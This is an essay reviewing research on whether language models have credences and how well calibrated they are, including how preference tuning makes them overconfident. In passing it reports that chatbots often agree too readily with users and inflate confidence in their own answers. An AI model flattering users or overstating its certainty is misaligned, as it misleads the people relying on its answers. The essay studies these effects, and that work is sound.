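Many economists treat credences as constructs that we derive from a person's choices. If the choices are consistent enough, we can describe the person as maximising expected value relative to some set of credences, whatever is going on in their head. Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute credences to language models must mean something else, because those researchers do not work from choices and they expect credences to explain how a model works. On the rival, mentalist view, a credence is a real state that causes behaviour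 in combination with the person's desires. So the attribution, taken literally, is true only if the model has an internal state that plays the same kind of role.

If a language model has credences, they are states of a computer, not a brain, so different materials must be able to realise the same mental state. The simplest way to allow this is to accept functionalism, the view that a state's role makes it the mental state it is, and to add that the relevant roles are computational. A person can hold this view about credences without holding it about conscious experience.

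Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside what models report about themselves, since a system trained to mimic human text might produce such reports even if it had no credences. A better argument is that credences explain some of what models can do, such as using text commands to move through a simulated environment and then describing its layout, though statistical patterns in language might explain that too.

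More direct evidence comes from probes, small networks that researchers train to predict from a model's internal activity whether the sentence it is processing is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activity contains some information about truth. This is not enough to show that the model has a credence, which is a particular degree of confidence in a particular proposition. Keeling and Street note that a probe could succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth.

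### Why the measures may miss a credence

Keeling and Street also find a separate problem with each way of measuring credences. The number a model states is randomly sampled. A model that writes "75%" could have written "85%" on another attempt, so a single report cannot be a direct reading of its credence. But people's reports vary too, and Keeling and Street allow that the typical report over many attempts might be informative.

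Agreement among samples depends on settings that the user chooses. One is temperature, the number by which the software divides the network's raw scores before converting them into probabilities. Suppose a model gives two possible one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1. With the same weights, the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 2. Users can also limit sampling to the most likely tokens, and a strict enough limit will make the model give the same answer every time, with an apparent confidence of 100%.

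Keeling and Street suggest that the neutral settings are the temperature developers use in training (normally 1) and no limit on which tokens can be sampled. These settings remove the distortion, but Keeling and Street say we still lack a reason to think that the spread of answers reflects the model's credences. The analogy with people does not give us one, because someone who is 70% sure that Smyth composed the opera will say "Smyth" every time we ask for their best answer, not seven times out of ten. The share of samples can only represent a credence if training gives the model a tendency to spread its answers in proportion to its uncertainty.

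To get from token probabilities to credences, we need what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. Suppose we ask a model whether Ethel Smyth composed *The Wreckers*, and its probabilities for the first token of the reply are 0.55 for "Yes", 0.10 for "Absolutely", 0.15 for "No", 0.12 for "Probably" and 0.08 for various irrelevant words. Keeling and Street consider these principles:

- The credence is the probability of "Yes", 0.55. But "Absolutely" affirms the same thing, and it would be arbitrary to ignore it.
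- The credence is the total for all the affirmative tokens, 0.65. But the total for denials is 0.15, and the two should add up to 1.
- The credence is the affirmative share of all affirmations and denials, 0.65 out of 0.80, or about 0.81. But this leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim.

"Probably" is difficult to include because it has its own probability and also expresses a degree of confidence, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. The figures also change when we reword the question. These are good reasons not to equate any one of the figures with a credence. They are weaker objections to the view that the figures are evidence of a credence, since under all three principles the model is more inclined to accept the claim than to deny it.

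### How far the measures agree

If the measures were all rough signs of one underlying state, they should tend to rise and fall together. Early studies mostly compared how well calibrated the measures were, and their results conflicted. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that, in models tuned with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Two studies from 2024 found that stated confidence did worse than token probability on less common questions, and worse than agreement among samples.

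Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, examined how closely the confidence a model states agrees with the probability it assigns to its answer. They tested 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight tasks with fixed sets of answers, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model chose an answer and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the rating and the probability of the chosen answer was only 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When ratings and probabilities were averaged for each task, model and prompt, the correlation between these averages was 0.48, but largely because tuned models scored higher on both. Among tuned models alone, it was practically zero.

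Part of the explanation is that the ratings hardly vary. Tuned models in particular tend to give ratings near the top of the scale, so easy and hard questions get similar ratings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion weights, state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The ratings are also easy to change. Zhang and colleagues found that criticism, approval and irrelevant text before the question all raised the ratings and weakened their relation to token probability.

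When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, each question 16 times, a majority vote was right 73% of the time, and weighting the votes by the model's stated confidence raised this to 78%. This was a small test of one model, but it suggests that stated confidence can be useful even where it matches token probability poorly. Similarly, in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation with two models, stated and internal measures of confidence performed about equally well but had little or no correlation with each other.

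Token probability is also unstable, because it depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open tuned models on four sets of questions and calculated each answer's token probability after different introductory texts, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed. Token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The text also affected how well token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A right answer scored higher than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time after the original prompt, compared with 70% for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the text clearly reversed whether token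 probability or stated confidence was better calibrated.

Some of this shift is probably due to wording again. A chatbot often replies to a bare question in a full sentence, so the short answer "Paris" has a low probability even if the model has no doubt about the city. In line with this, most of the shift appeared when the instruction was changed to ask for a short guess, and the shift was much smaller for most of the models when they answered with an option's letter.

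Stated confidence also depends on the form of an answer. When Kim and Kang supplied correct answers for the models to rate, the models stated 11 points more confidence in a standard form of the answer than in an alternative form. They stated only about 6 points more confidence in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones.

Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of calibration between models, as they do with Brier scores. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the model that had looked better calibrated was often worse calibrated once they controlled for accuracy. This held whether they measured confidence by stated confidence, P(True) or agreement among samples.

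Liu and Cohan compared hedging words with agreement among samples in 13 models. Because a model might use "probably" differently from us but still consistently, they averaged the sample agreement of the sentences containing each hedge, then checked how well this average predicted sample agreement elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all had similar averages, which makes small errors easier to get. Most models seemed to rank their hedges fairly consistently across datasets. But when Liu and Cohan excluded sentences with no hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, because its hedges mostly showed whether it was unsure, not how unsure it was.

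### Two replies

A functionalist can reply that a state that plays the role of a credence is a credence, even if we can't measure it exactly, just as we can't measure human credences exactly. That role includes responding to evidence and influencing several kinds of behaviour, such as which answer someone gives, whether they hedge, and what risks they take based on the answer.

Token probability plays part of the role that functionalists assign to credence, since it determines which answers the model tends to give. Its weak correlations with stated confidence suggest that it has much less influence on what the model says about its confidence. A functionalist could say that the model has credences but reports them badly, as people with poor insight into their own minds do, or that it only partly has credences. But a functionalist can't easily treat stated confidence and token probability as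 two measures of the same state. Stated confidence may still draw on some other internal state. Kim and Kang's results also make it hard to say what the model's credence in an answer was before anyone chose a prompt, unless differences of wording explain most of the shift they found.

Someone who doubts that models have mental states can still assess their outputs as if they were claims, as DeVilling does. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) defends the related view that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, but we treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe and can still gain knowledge from them. If so, we can check a stated "70%" against outcomes without settling whether anything in the model is 70% confident.

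That is all we need to measure calibration, but it supports the first premise only in a weak sense, because the confidence is part of our interpretation of the output. A deflationist could agree with this. The model has confidence of its own only if the functionalist is right about some state inside it, and the evidence so far doesn't settle that.

### Whether models assert anything

When a model writes "I'm 70% sure it was Smyth", it seems to be making an assertion, which means putting a claim forward as true, but whether it is actually doing so is controversial. Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024) gives reasons on both sides. Giving information is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and chatbots often defend what they have said or withdraw it when a user shows it was wrong. But assertion also seems to require understanding and a capacity for beliefs and intentions. For example,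 if ants happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not be asserting anything. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are borderline cases, which they call proto-asserters.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an asserter must be open to sanction by the people it talks to. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. We still can't sanction it, because losing credibility is not bad for it. They think present chatbots probably lack interests too, even though tuning makes them respond to people's judgements of their replies.

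Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that present models cannot assert even if they have beliefs. Asserting, in Almotahari's sense, requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when a conversation goes well, and so the ability to cooperate. A cooperative speaker has "discursive respect", a disposition to take the other person's aim in the conversation into account and act accordingly. In a joint activity, we ought to return such respect. You would owe someone an explanation or an apology if you walked away while they were halfway through a sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is replying. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has no discursive respect for you and so can't make assertions.

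One could agree about the browser tab and still reject the inference. Perhaps we owe respect in return only to those we can treat unfairly. A system might then take our aims into account and act on them without our owing it anything. Almotahari would answer that a disposition without this moral standing is not the attitude that explains human cooperation. This seems to me a dispute about what cooperation requires, with little bearing on whether a model has degrees of confidence.

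Most claims about language models' calibration could still be true if models do not assert anything. Token probabilities and agreement among samples are not speech acts. Stated confidence can still be calibrated, as a gauge can, and Almotahari suggests that we might learn things from models as we learn the time from a reliable clock. Calibration could still be a competence of the model, and a success could still be due to the model's ability, provided that the model succeeds at something other than asserting, such as producing an answer or representing a claim as likely. But we could not call the model sincere about its uncertainty, or give it the kind of credit we give a witness who vouches for something. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that if we deny that chatbots speak at all, we need not broaden our notion of responsibility to include them.

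Almotahari also raises a potentially more damaging doubt. Following the philosopher Michael Dummett, Almotahari suggests that understanding what it is for a sentence to be true involves knowing how to aim at truth when making assertions, much as understanding what it is to win at chess involves knowing that players aim to win. If present models lack this ability in the way Almotahari describes, they do not understand what it is for an English sentence to be true. P(True) depends on how a model uses the word "true", and stated confidence is a model's report of how likely an answer is to be correct, so it would be unclear what either number meant. Almotahari presents this as a challenge that defenders of models might be able to meet. It affects agreement among samples less, since researchers only have to count the answers.

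## Why pretraining produces calibration

Base models are often well calibrated, although nobody trains them to judge their own answers. The usual explanation is that pretraining minimises a score that is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

### Log loss

In pretraining, the network's penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty, the log loss, is 0.36 (with natural logarithms) if that probability was 0.7 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

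The penalties for successive tokens add up to the penalty for the whole answer. If a model gives "Ethel" a probability of 0.7 and then "Smyth" 0.98, the penalties are 0.357 and 0.020. Their sum, 0.377, is the penalty for giving the whole answer a probability of 0.686. So training on single tokens also trains the probabilities of complete answers.

Log loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. Suppose that the training text contains 100 similar questions with two possible answers each. The model always gives 0.9 to the answer it favours, but the text continues with that answer only 60 times. The average penalty depends on the probability as follows:

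| Probability of the favoured answer | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.984 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |

Training finds the minimum loss by making small adjustments to the weights. Suppose the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.9, but the text continues with that answer in 60 of 100 cases and with the other answer in 40. Each of the 60 cases raises the favoured answer's raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, and each of the 40 lowers it in proportion to 0.9. The increases total 6 and the decreases 36, so the probability falls until it reaches 0.6, where both totals are 24.

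Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a general version of this argument. Take all the statements to which a model gives a probability above some threshold. Let M be the total probability that the model gives to this group, and T the share of the training text that falls in it. Now multiply the probability of every statement in the group by a factor s, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again. If L is the original log loss, the new loss is:

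L(s) = L − T ln s + ln(1 − M + sM)

At s = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this function is M − T. If the model gives the group more probability than its share of the text, slightly lowering s reduces the loss, and if it gives the group less, slightly raising s does. The slope is zero only when M = T, so a model with a gap between them can still be improved easily. In the example with two answers, the slope is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and the best s is one-sixth, which lowers the model's probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

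This result covers only one group at one threshold, whereas ECE adds up the errors at every level of confidence. Kalai and colleagues also note that a model could meet the result's condition without having learned anything about language, by giving every possible string the same probability.

### When no adjustment would help

The argument assumes that training can find the improvement. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, state that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no fixed rule for replacing its probabilities with others, such as "wherever the model gives 0.9, make it 0.6", would reduce its expected loss under any strictly proper scoring rule. That example reduces the loss if answers at 0.9 are right 60% of the time, but if they are right 90% of the time, any change at that level increases it.

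A model can meet this condition and still be far from the best possible model. Model B, which gave 0.75 to every answer, meets it, because knowing only that B gave 0.75 does not help anyone improve on 0.75.

Błasiok and colleagues also prove a version for models that are only nearly calibrated. They consider only rules that change similar probabilities by similar amounts, and they measure calibration error without sorting answers into groups. With squared loss, the square of this error is at most the largest reduction in loss that such a rule could achieve. So if no such rule could cut the loss by more than 0.01, the calibration error is at most 0.1.

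Minimising a proper score does not guarantee that a model meets the condition. Logistic regression, a statistical method that fits an S-shaped curve, minimises log loss but can be badly miscalibrated. In one example, the true probability of an outcome is 0 on the left of a scale, 0.5 in the middle and 1 on the right. No S-shaped curve fits these steps, and logistic regression cannot add the correction that would repair its probabilities.

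A large neural network is more flexible, since a few extra layers could make such a correction. Błasiok and colleagues therefore think a well-trained network has probably already made it, but they present this as a heuristic explanation, not a theorem. The improvement also has to show up on new data. Earlier image classifiers learned small training sets almost perfectly and were often overconfident on new pictures. Developers train language models on so much text that lower loss on the training text usually means lower loss on new text too.

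Log loss also rewards discrimination. If we score model A's confidence in its own answers by log loss, its average penalty is 0.50, compared with 0.56 for model B, because A gives 0.9 to the easy questions and 0.6 to the hard ones. A network that can tell easy questions from hard ones can use that difference to reduce its loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) similarly expect a model to be calibrated on each of several sets of questions if it can easily recognise which set a question belongs to and predict the spread of its own answers. This gives defenders of competence a partial answer to the problem of how to sort the questions, because pretraining should produce calibration within the categories that the network can readily distinguish.

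### Calibrated to text

In all these arguments, a model's probabilities come to match how often a given continuation comes next in the text. The loss does not measure whether that continuation is true.

A model that is calibrated to text is also calibrated to the truth when the relevant text is correct. Suppose a model trains on a large collection of quizzes that print only correct answers. After training, about 60% of the options to which the model gives a probability of 0.6 will be the printed answer. Since the quizzes contain no mistakes, about 60% of those options will also be correct. Real quizzes contain some mistakes, but if the right answer dominates, the share of options that are printed as the answer will be close to the share that are correct. Multiple-choice questions also avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways.

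When errors are common in the training text, a model can be calibrated to the text without being calibrated to the truth. Suppose that 80% of the sentences about Australia's capital name Canberra and 20% name Sydney. A model that matched the text exactly would give Canberra a probability of 0.8. On 100 questions like this one, it would favour the right answer every time with a confidence of 0.8, so it would be underconfident. On 100 questions about popular myths, where 80% of the sentences give the wrong answer, it would favour the wrong answer every time with the same confidence. The model would be calibrated to the text in both cases, but it would be calibrated to the truth only if the questions happened to be mixed in the right proportion, such as 80 like the Canberra one and 20 about myths.

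The probability that a model makes a claim can also differ from the probability that the claim is true because people write some truths more often than others. Few people write that 572 is less than 120,523, so a model with no prompt will hardly ever produce that sentence, although it is certainly true. Asking the model a question removes much of this difference because it narrows the possible replies.

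### Facts that occur only once

A model calibrated to text will make false statements even when the text contains none. Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a particular person had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. They call a model calibrated if, on average, the claims it produces with a given probability appear in human writing with that same probability.

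Their proof uses a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of these were of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 20%. Applied to facts about lunches, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that 20% of the statements about lunches in the training text occur exactly once. Then about 20% of the statements about lunches in new human writing will be ones that the model has never seen.
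2. To match human writing, the model must give about 20% of its probability on this topic to statements it has never seen.
3. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones. So nearly all of this 20% goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability over the choice of training text, a model's rate of false statements is at least the share of facts seen once, minus the model's miscalibration and some small corrections. They also describe a procedure that comes close to this minimum by memorising the facts in the training text and mixing them with random unseen claims in the right proportion. They say the procedure is neither efficient nor a good language model, but it is nearly calibrated in their sense.

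The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never make a mistake. But it would not be calibrated to the training text, because its output would not match that text. The theorem also does not explain every invented fact. Models notoriously invent articles, but Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for this, since most published articles appear in many reference lists and indexes. They suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible.

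Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

A model can be calibrated to truth and still give false answers with no sign of doubt. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date will be right in about one of every 365 such cases, so the probabilities are calibrated. But the software picks one date, and the user sees a plain statement that is almost certainly false. Asking again would reveal the uncertainty, because the model would almost certainly give a different date.

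### Early tests

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether base models are calibrated to truth in practice, using four Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion weights. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, calibration improved with size, and the largest models were well calibrated. Across individual tasks, they found no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

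The results depended on the format. The models did best when the question listed lettered options and the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters. A few worked examples in the prompt also helped. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can compare several concrete answers without being good at judging whether any one of them is right.

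They then tested P(True). On answers taken from existing tests, it was well calibrated for the largest model except near 0 and 1, where the model was overconfident. The models were worse at judging their own answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing a model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. On nearly all the tasks, answers that the largest model rated more likely true than false were right much more often than its answers overall.

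Finally, Kadavath and colleagues trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. The training target for each trivia question was the share of correct answers among 30 samples. On new trivia questions, the predictions were very well calibrated. In 86% of comparisons, the largest model gave a higher score to a question it could usually answer than to one it usually got wrong. This fell to 62% on school mathematics problems and 61% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where 50% is chance. The models had learned something general about which questions they could answer, but on unfamiliar tasks their probabilities were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low.

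Misconceptions in the training text do not necessarily spoil calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common false beliefs, as long as the model could see the answer options. An exam-like format may lead a model to predict the answer in an answer key instead of what people commonly say. Nakkiran and colleagues expect, but did not test, that models might be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA when they answer freely, because the dataset differs so much from ordinary text.

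### Base models in 2025 and 2026

Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration on open-ended questions, where the older method of comparing answer letters does not apply. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with five worked examples in each prompt. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and checked whether that group's answer was right.

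Nearly all the base models were well calibrated by this measure, whether they answered in a word or in a sentence. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration did not improve with size. Even models with fewer than a billion weights were well calibrated, although they knew much less than larger ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend the argument about log loss from tokens to meanings. If a model answers with 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer. But the model generates one token at a time, so to lower the probability of every answer that means "Paris", it has to adjust the probabilities of its first token according to what the full answer is likely to mean. They therefore predict that a model will be calibrated when it can easily work out, from the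 question alone, how its own answers will be distributed, even if it does not know which answer is right.

They proved that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left. Applying this result to real models relies partly on conjecture, so they tested the prediction. They added a small set of weights to base models and trained these weights to predict the distribution of each model's own answers to school mathematics problems. The models that could learn to do this were well calibrated. Calibration was poor only when the models reasoned step by step before answering, or when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

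Step-by-step reasoning made base models underconfident on the mathematics problems. On the easier set, the most common answer was almost always right, but too few samples agreed with it. A model often cannot predict its answer until it has worked through the problem, so the mechanism that calibrates quick answers cannot work in these cases.

Calibration also depends on how we measure confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that one base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects, when its confidence was measured by the probability it assigned to "True". The error was 0.32 when the model expressed its confidence in words and 0.35 when it gave a percentage. Log loss rewards a model for predicting the percentages that people write, whether or not those percentages match its own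 accuracy.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) tests calibration on longer text by checking whether a model's uncertainty about the text it generates matches how well it predicts human text. Four families of models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens, and they were miscalibrated. Larger models did better, and their improvement roughly matched the theoretical prediction that a model ten times as large would have about half the error on programs but only about a fifth less on stories. Good calibration on short factual answers is therefore weak evidence of good calibration across a whole page.

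### An incentive or a by-product?

Those who consider calibration a competence can argue that base models are calibrated for a good reason. Pretraining applies a score that rewards accurate probabilities, as the Brier score does for weather forecasters, and we would normally say that a forecaster who improved under such a score had learned something. The calibration also extends to questions the model has not seen, so it is not a record of past results. On Tang's reading of Ramsey, we may have to judge a habit of belief by the wider habit that formed it. Pretraining seems to be a good habit of that kind, at least on subjects where most of what people write is true.

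The deflationist will stress that last condition. If the same network were trained on quizzes that consistently printed wrong answers, log loss would fit its probabilities to those answers just as well. The network would be as well calibrated to its text as before, but it would be confident in falsehoods. On this view, calibration to truth is only a by-product of copying what people wrote. Ohlhorst holds the same view of any truth in a model's output.

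A model's dependence on good sources doesn't by itself settle whether its calibration is a competence. A person who learned only from false books would also be confidently wrong, and we don't conclude from this that people who learn from good books lack competence. But a person can usually check a book against the world, while a base model in pretraining can only check text against more text. So even if the mechanism works exactly as these researchers describe, it remains an open question, raised by Ohlhorst, whether a system that predicts text aims at truth at all.

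However, the findings of Nakkiran and colleagues make "copying" too simple a description. To be calibrated over meanings, a model apparently must have information about how its possible answers are distributed before it starts to write. Copying token frequencies would not be enough. Kalai and Vempala mention old programs that predicted each word from the previous two, which were calibrated token by token and wrote mostly gibberish. But information about how answers are distributed does not identify the true one, and a model with half a billion weights can have it while getting most of the hard questions wrong.

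## What preference tuning does to calibration

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 includes two calibration curves, which show how often the model was right on multiple-choice exam questions at each level of confidence. Confidence and accuracy nearly matched before RLHF but not after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou et al., 2025) credits OpenAI with first observing this effect and reports that it appears across different models and preference-tuning methods.

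Most people use only tuned models. If a defence of calibration as a competence covers only base models, it leaves out nearly every model the public relies on.

### Six models before and after tuning

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the base and tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. They tested each tuned model both with the plain prompt used for the base model and in the chat format, which adds markers separating the user's words from the assistant's. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

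| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

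The paper reports that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 points and the Brier score by 6.5 points. The average ECE roughly tripled. The chat format added another 2.74 points of ECE and 1.1 points of accuracy.

All six models became less calibrated, but by very different amounts. The larger Llama model's ECE rose by about 0.02 and the smaller Gemma model's by 0.32. The tuned Gemma model got 57% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.38, close to the 0.43 it would have had if it had been certain of every answer.

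The researchers also asked the models to judge each of the four options separately. The average ECE of P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.27 in the tuned ones. The percentages the models stated were poorly calibrated even before tuning, with an average ECE of 0.39, which rose to 0.61 for tuned models in the chat format. But the chat format lowered the ECE of P(True) in three of the six models.

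In another experiment, researchers put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. When the answer appeared as the assistant's own, confidence was 16 points higher for P(True), 18 points higher for stated percentages, and 27 points higher when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. Chatbots often agree too readily with users, but that would have raised confidence in the users' answers instead.

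The paper suggests that a model trusts an answer in its own turn because it assumes it would only have given an answer it was confident in. That would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted all four options, one at a time, and the models became more confident in each. Their confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure, although only one option could be right.

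### Which stage does the damage

These comparisons measure the combined effect of everything developers did after pretraining. The paper calls the tuned versions "instruction-tuned" but does not specify which training each one received, so its results cannot separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference tuning. Developers often add a further kind of training. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) reports that the last stage for Qwen3 was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model gives several answers to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

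Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the other two were better. This is evidence that preference tuning caused most of the miscalibration in this model, although the comparison covers only one model family.

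Pretraining theory gives a reason to expect this. Instruction tuning normally uses the same log loss as pretraining, so it still rewards probabilities that match how often each reply appears in the examples. DPO and reinforcement learning use other objectives, which don't reward that match.

Xie and colleagues tested the objectives more directly. They started from a tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and applied supervised tuning, GRPO and DPO separately, using the same training data each time. The data covered seven tests, and they also trained the model to judge its own answers on them. They measured ECE and AUROC. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

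| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised tuning repaired most of the miscalibration, but GRPO and DPO did not. The paper's claim that these two methods degraded the model's confidence is stronger than its figures support, since ECE fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute this fall to the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between accuracy and confidence even if confidence stays too high. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised tuning reduced ECE to about 7% on a test of common sense and 4% on a content-moderation task, while GRPO gave about 3% more accuracy but left most confidence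 values near 1.

These experiments started from models that had already been tuned, so they are stronger evidence that GRPO and DPO fail to repair overconfidence than that either causes it. We also learn little from them about how human raters affect calibration, because Xie and colleagues trained on test questions instead of people's opinions of chat replies.

Supervised tuning can also harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that found instruction tuning and synthetic training data to be the main causes of miscalibration. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, cite work that traces overconfidence to the way tuning examples interact with what a model already knows. If the examples always give a firm answer, a model can learn to sound sure about things it knows little about.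 Log loss then calibrates the model to the examples, just as pretraining calibrates a base model to its text.

Tuning usually makes calibration worse, but the size of the effect depends on the model, the task and the training. In the earlier study of intent classification, three of eight tuned models were better calibrated than their base versions. Xie and colleagues found that GLM-4, a tuned model with 9 billion weights, had an ECE of 0.09 or less on all four of their classification tasks, but did much worse when judging its own free-form answers.

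### How optimising for reward concentrates probability

Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two answers to a question. A model trained with log loss on examples drawn in the same proportion would give the first answer a probability of 0.6. If the model is instead trained to maximize average reward, and the reward model scores the first answer even slightly higher, the best policy is to give that answer every time, because any probability on the second lowers the average.

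Developers usually limit this by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Reward models commonly score answers so that the difference between two rewards is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model gave both answers 0.5, the first answer ends up with these probabilities:

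| Strength of the penalty (β) | Probability of the first answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 |

With a weak penalty, a mild preference among people becomes near-certainty in the model. Even with β = 1, the model matches people's preferences only because it started at 0.5. If it had started at 0.6, it would have ended at 0.69. Xiao and colleagues call it preference collapse when a model favours one reply more strongly than people do. They argue that the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

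Rewarding correct answers instead of popular ones would still put pressure on calibration. Suppose a model's information makes one answer 60% likely and another 40% likely. If it gives them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time, but if it always gives the first, it will be right 60% of the time. Training for correctness therefore favours always giving the more likely answer.

This makes the overconfidence of tuned models harder to interpret. A model trained to give its best answer may give the same one every time, as a person who is only 70% sure of it would. The probability of the answer then measures the model's choice, not how sure it is. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because P(True), which comes from asking the model directly whether an answer is correct, also became less calibrated after tuning.

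### Confident wording and exam marks

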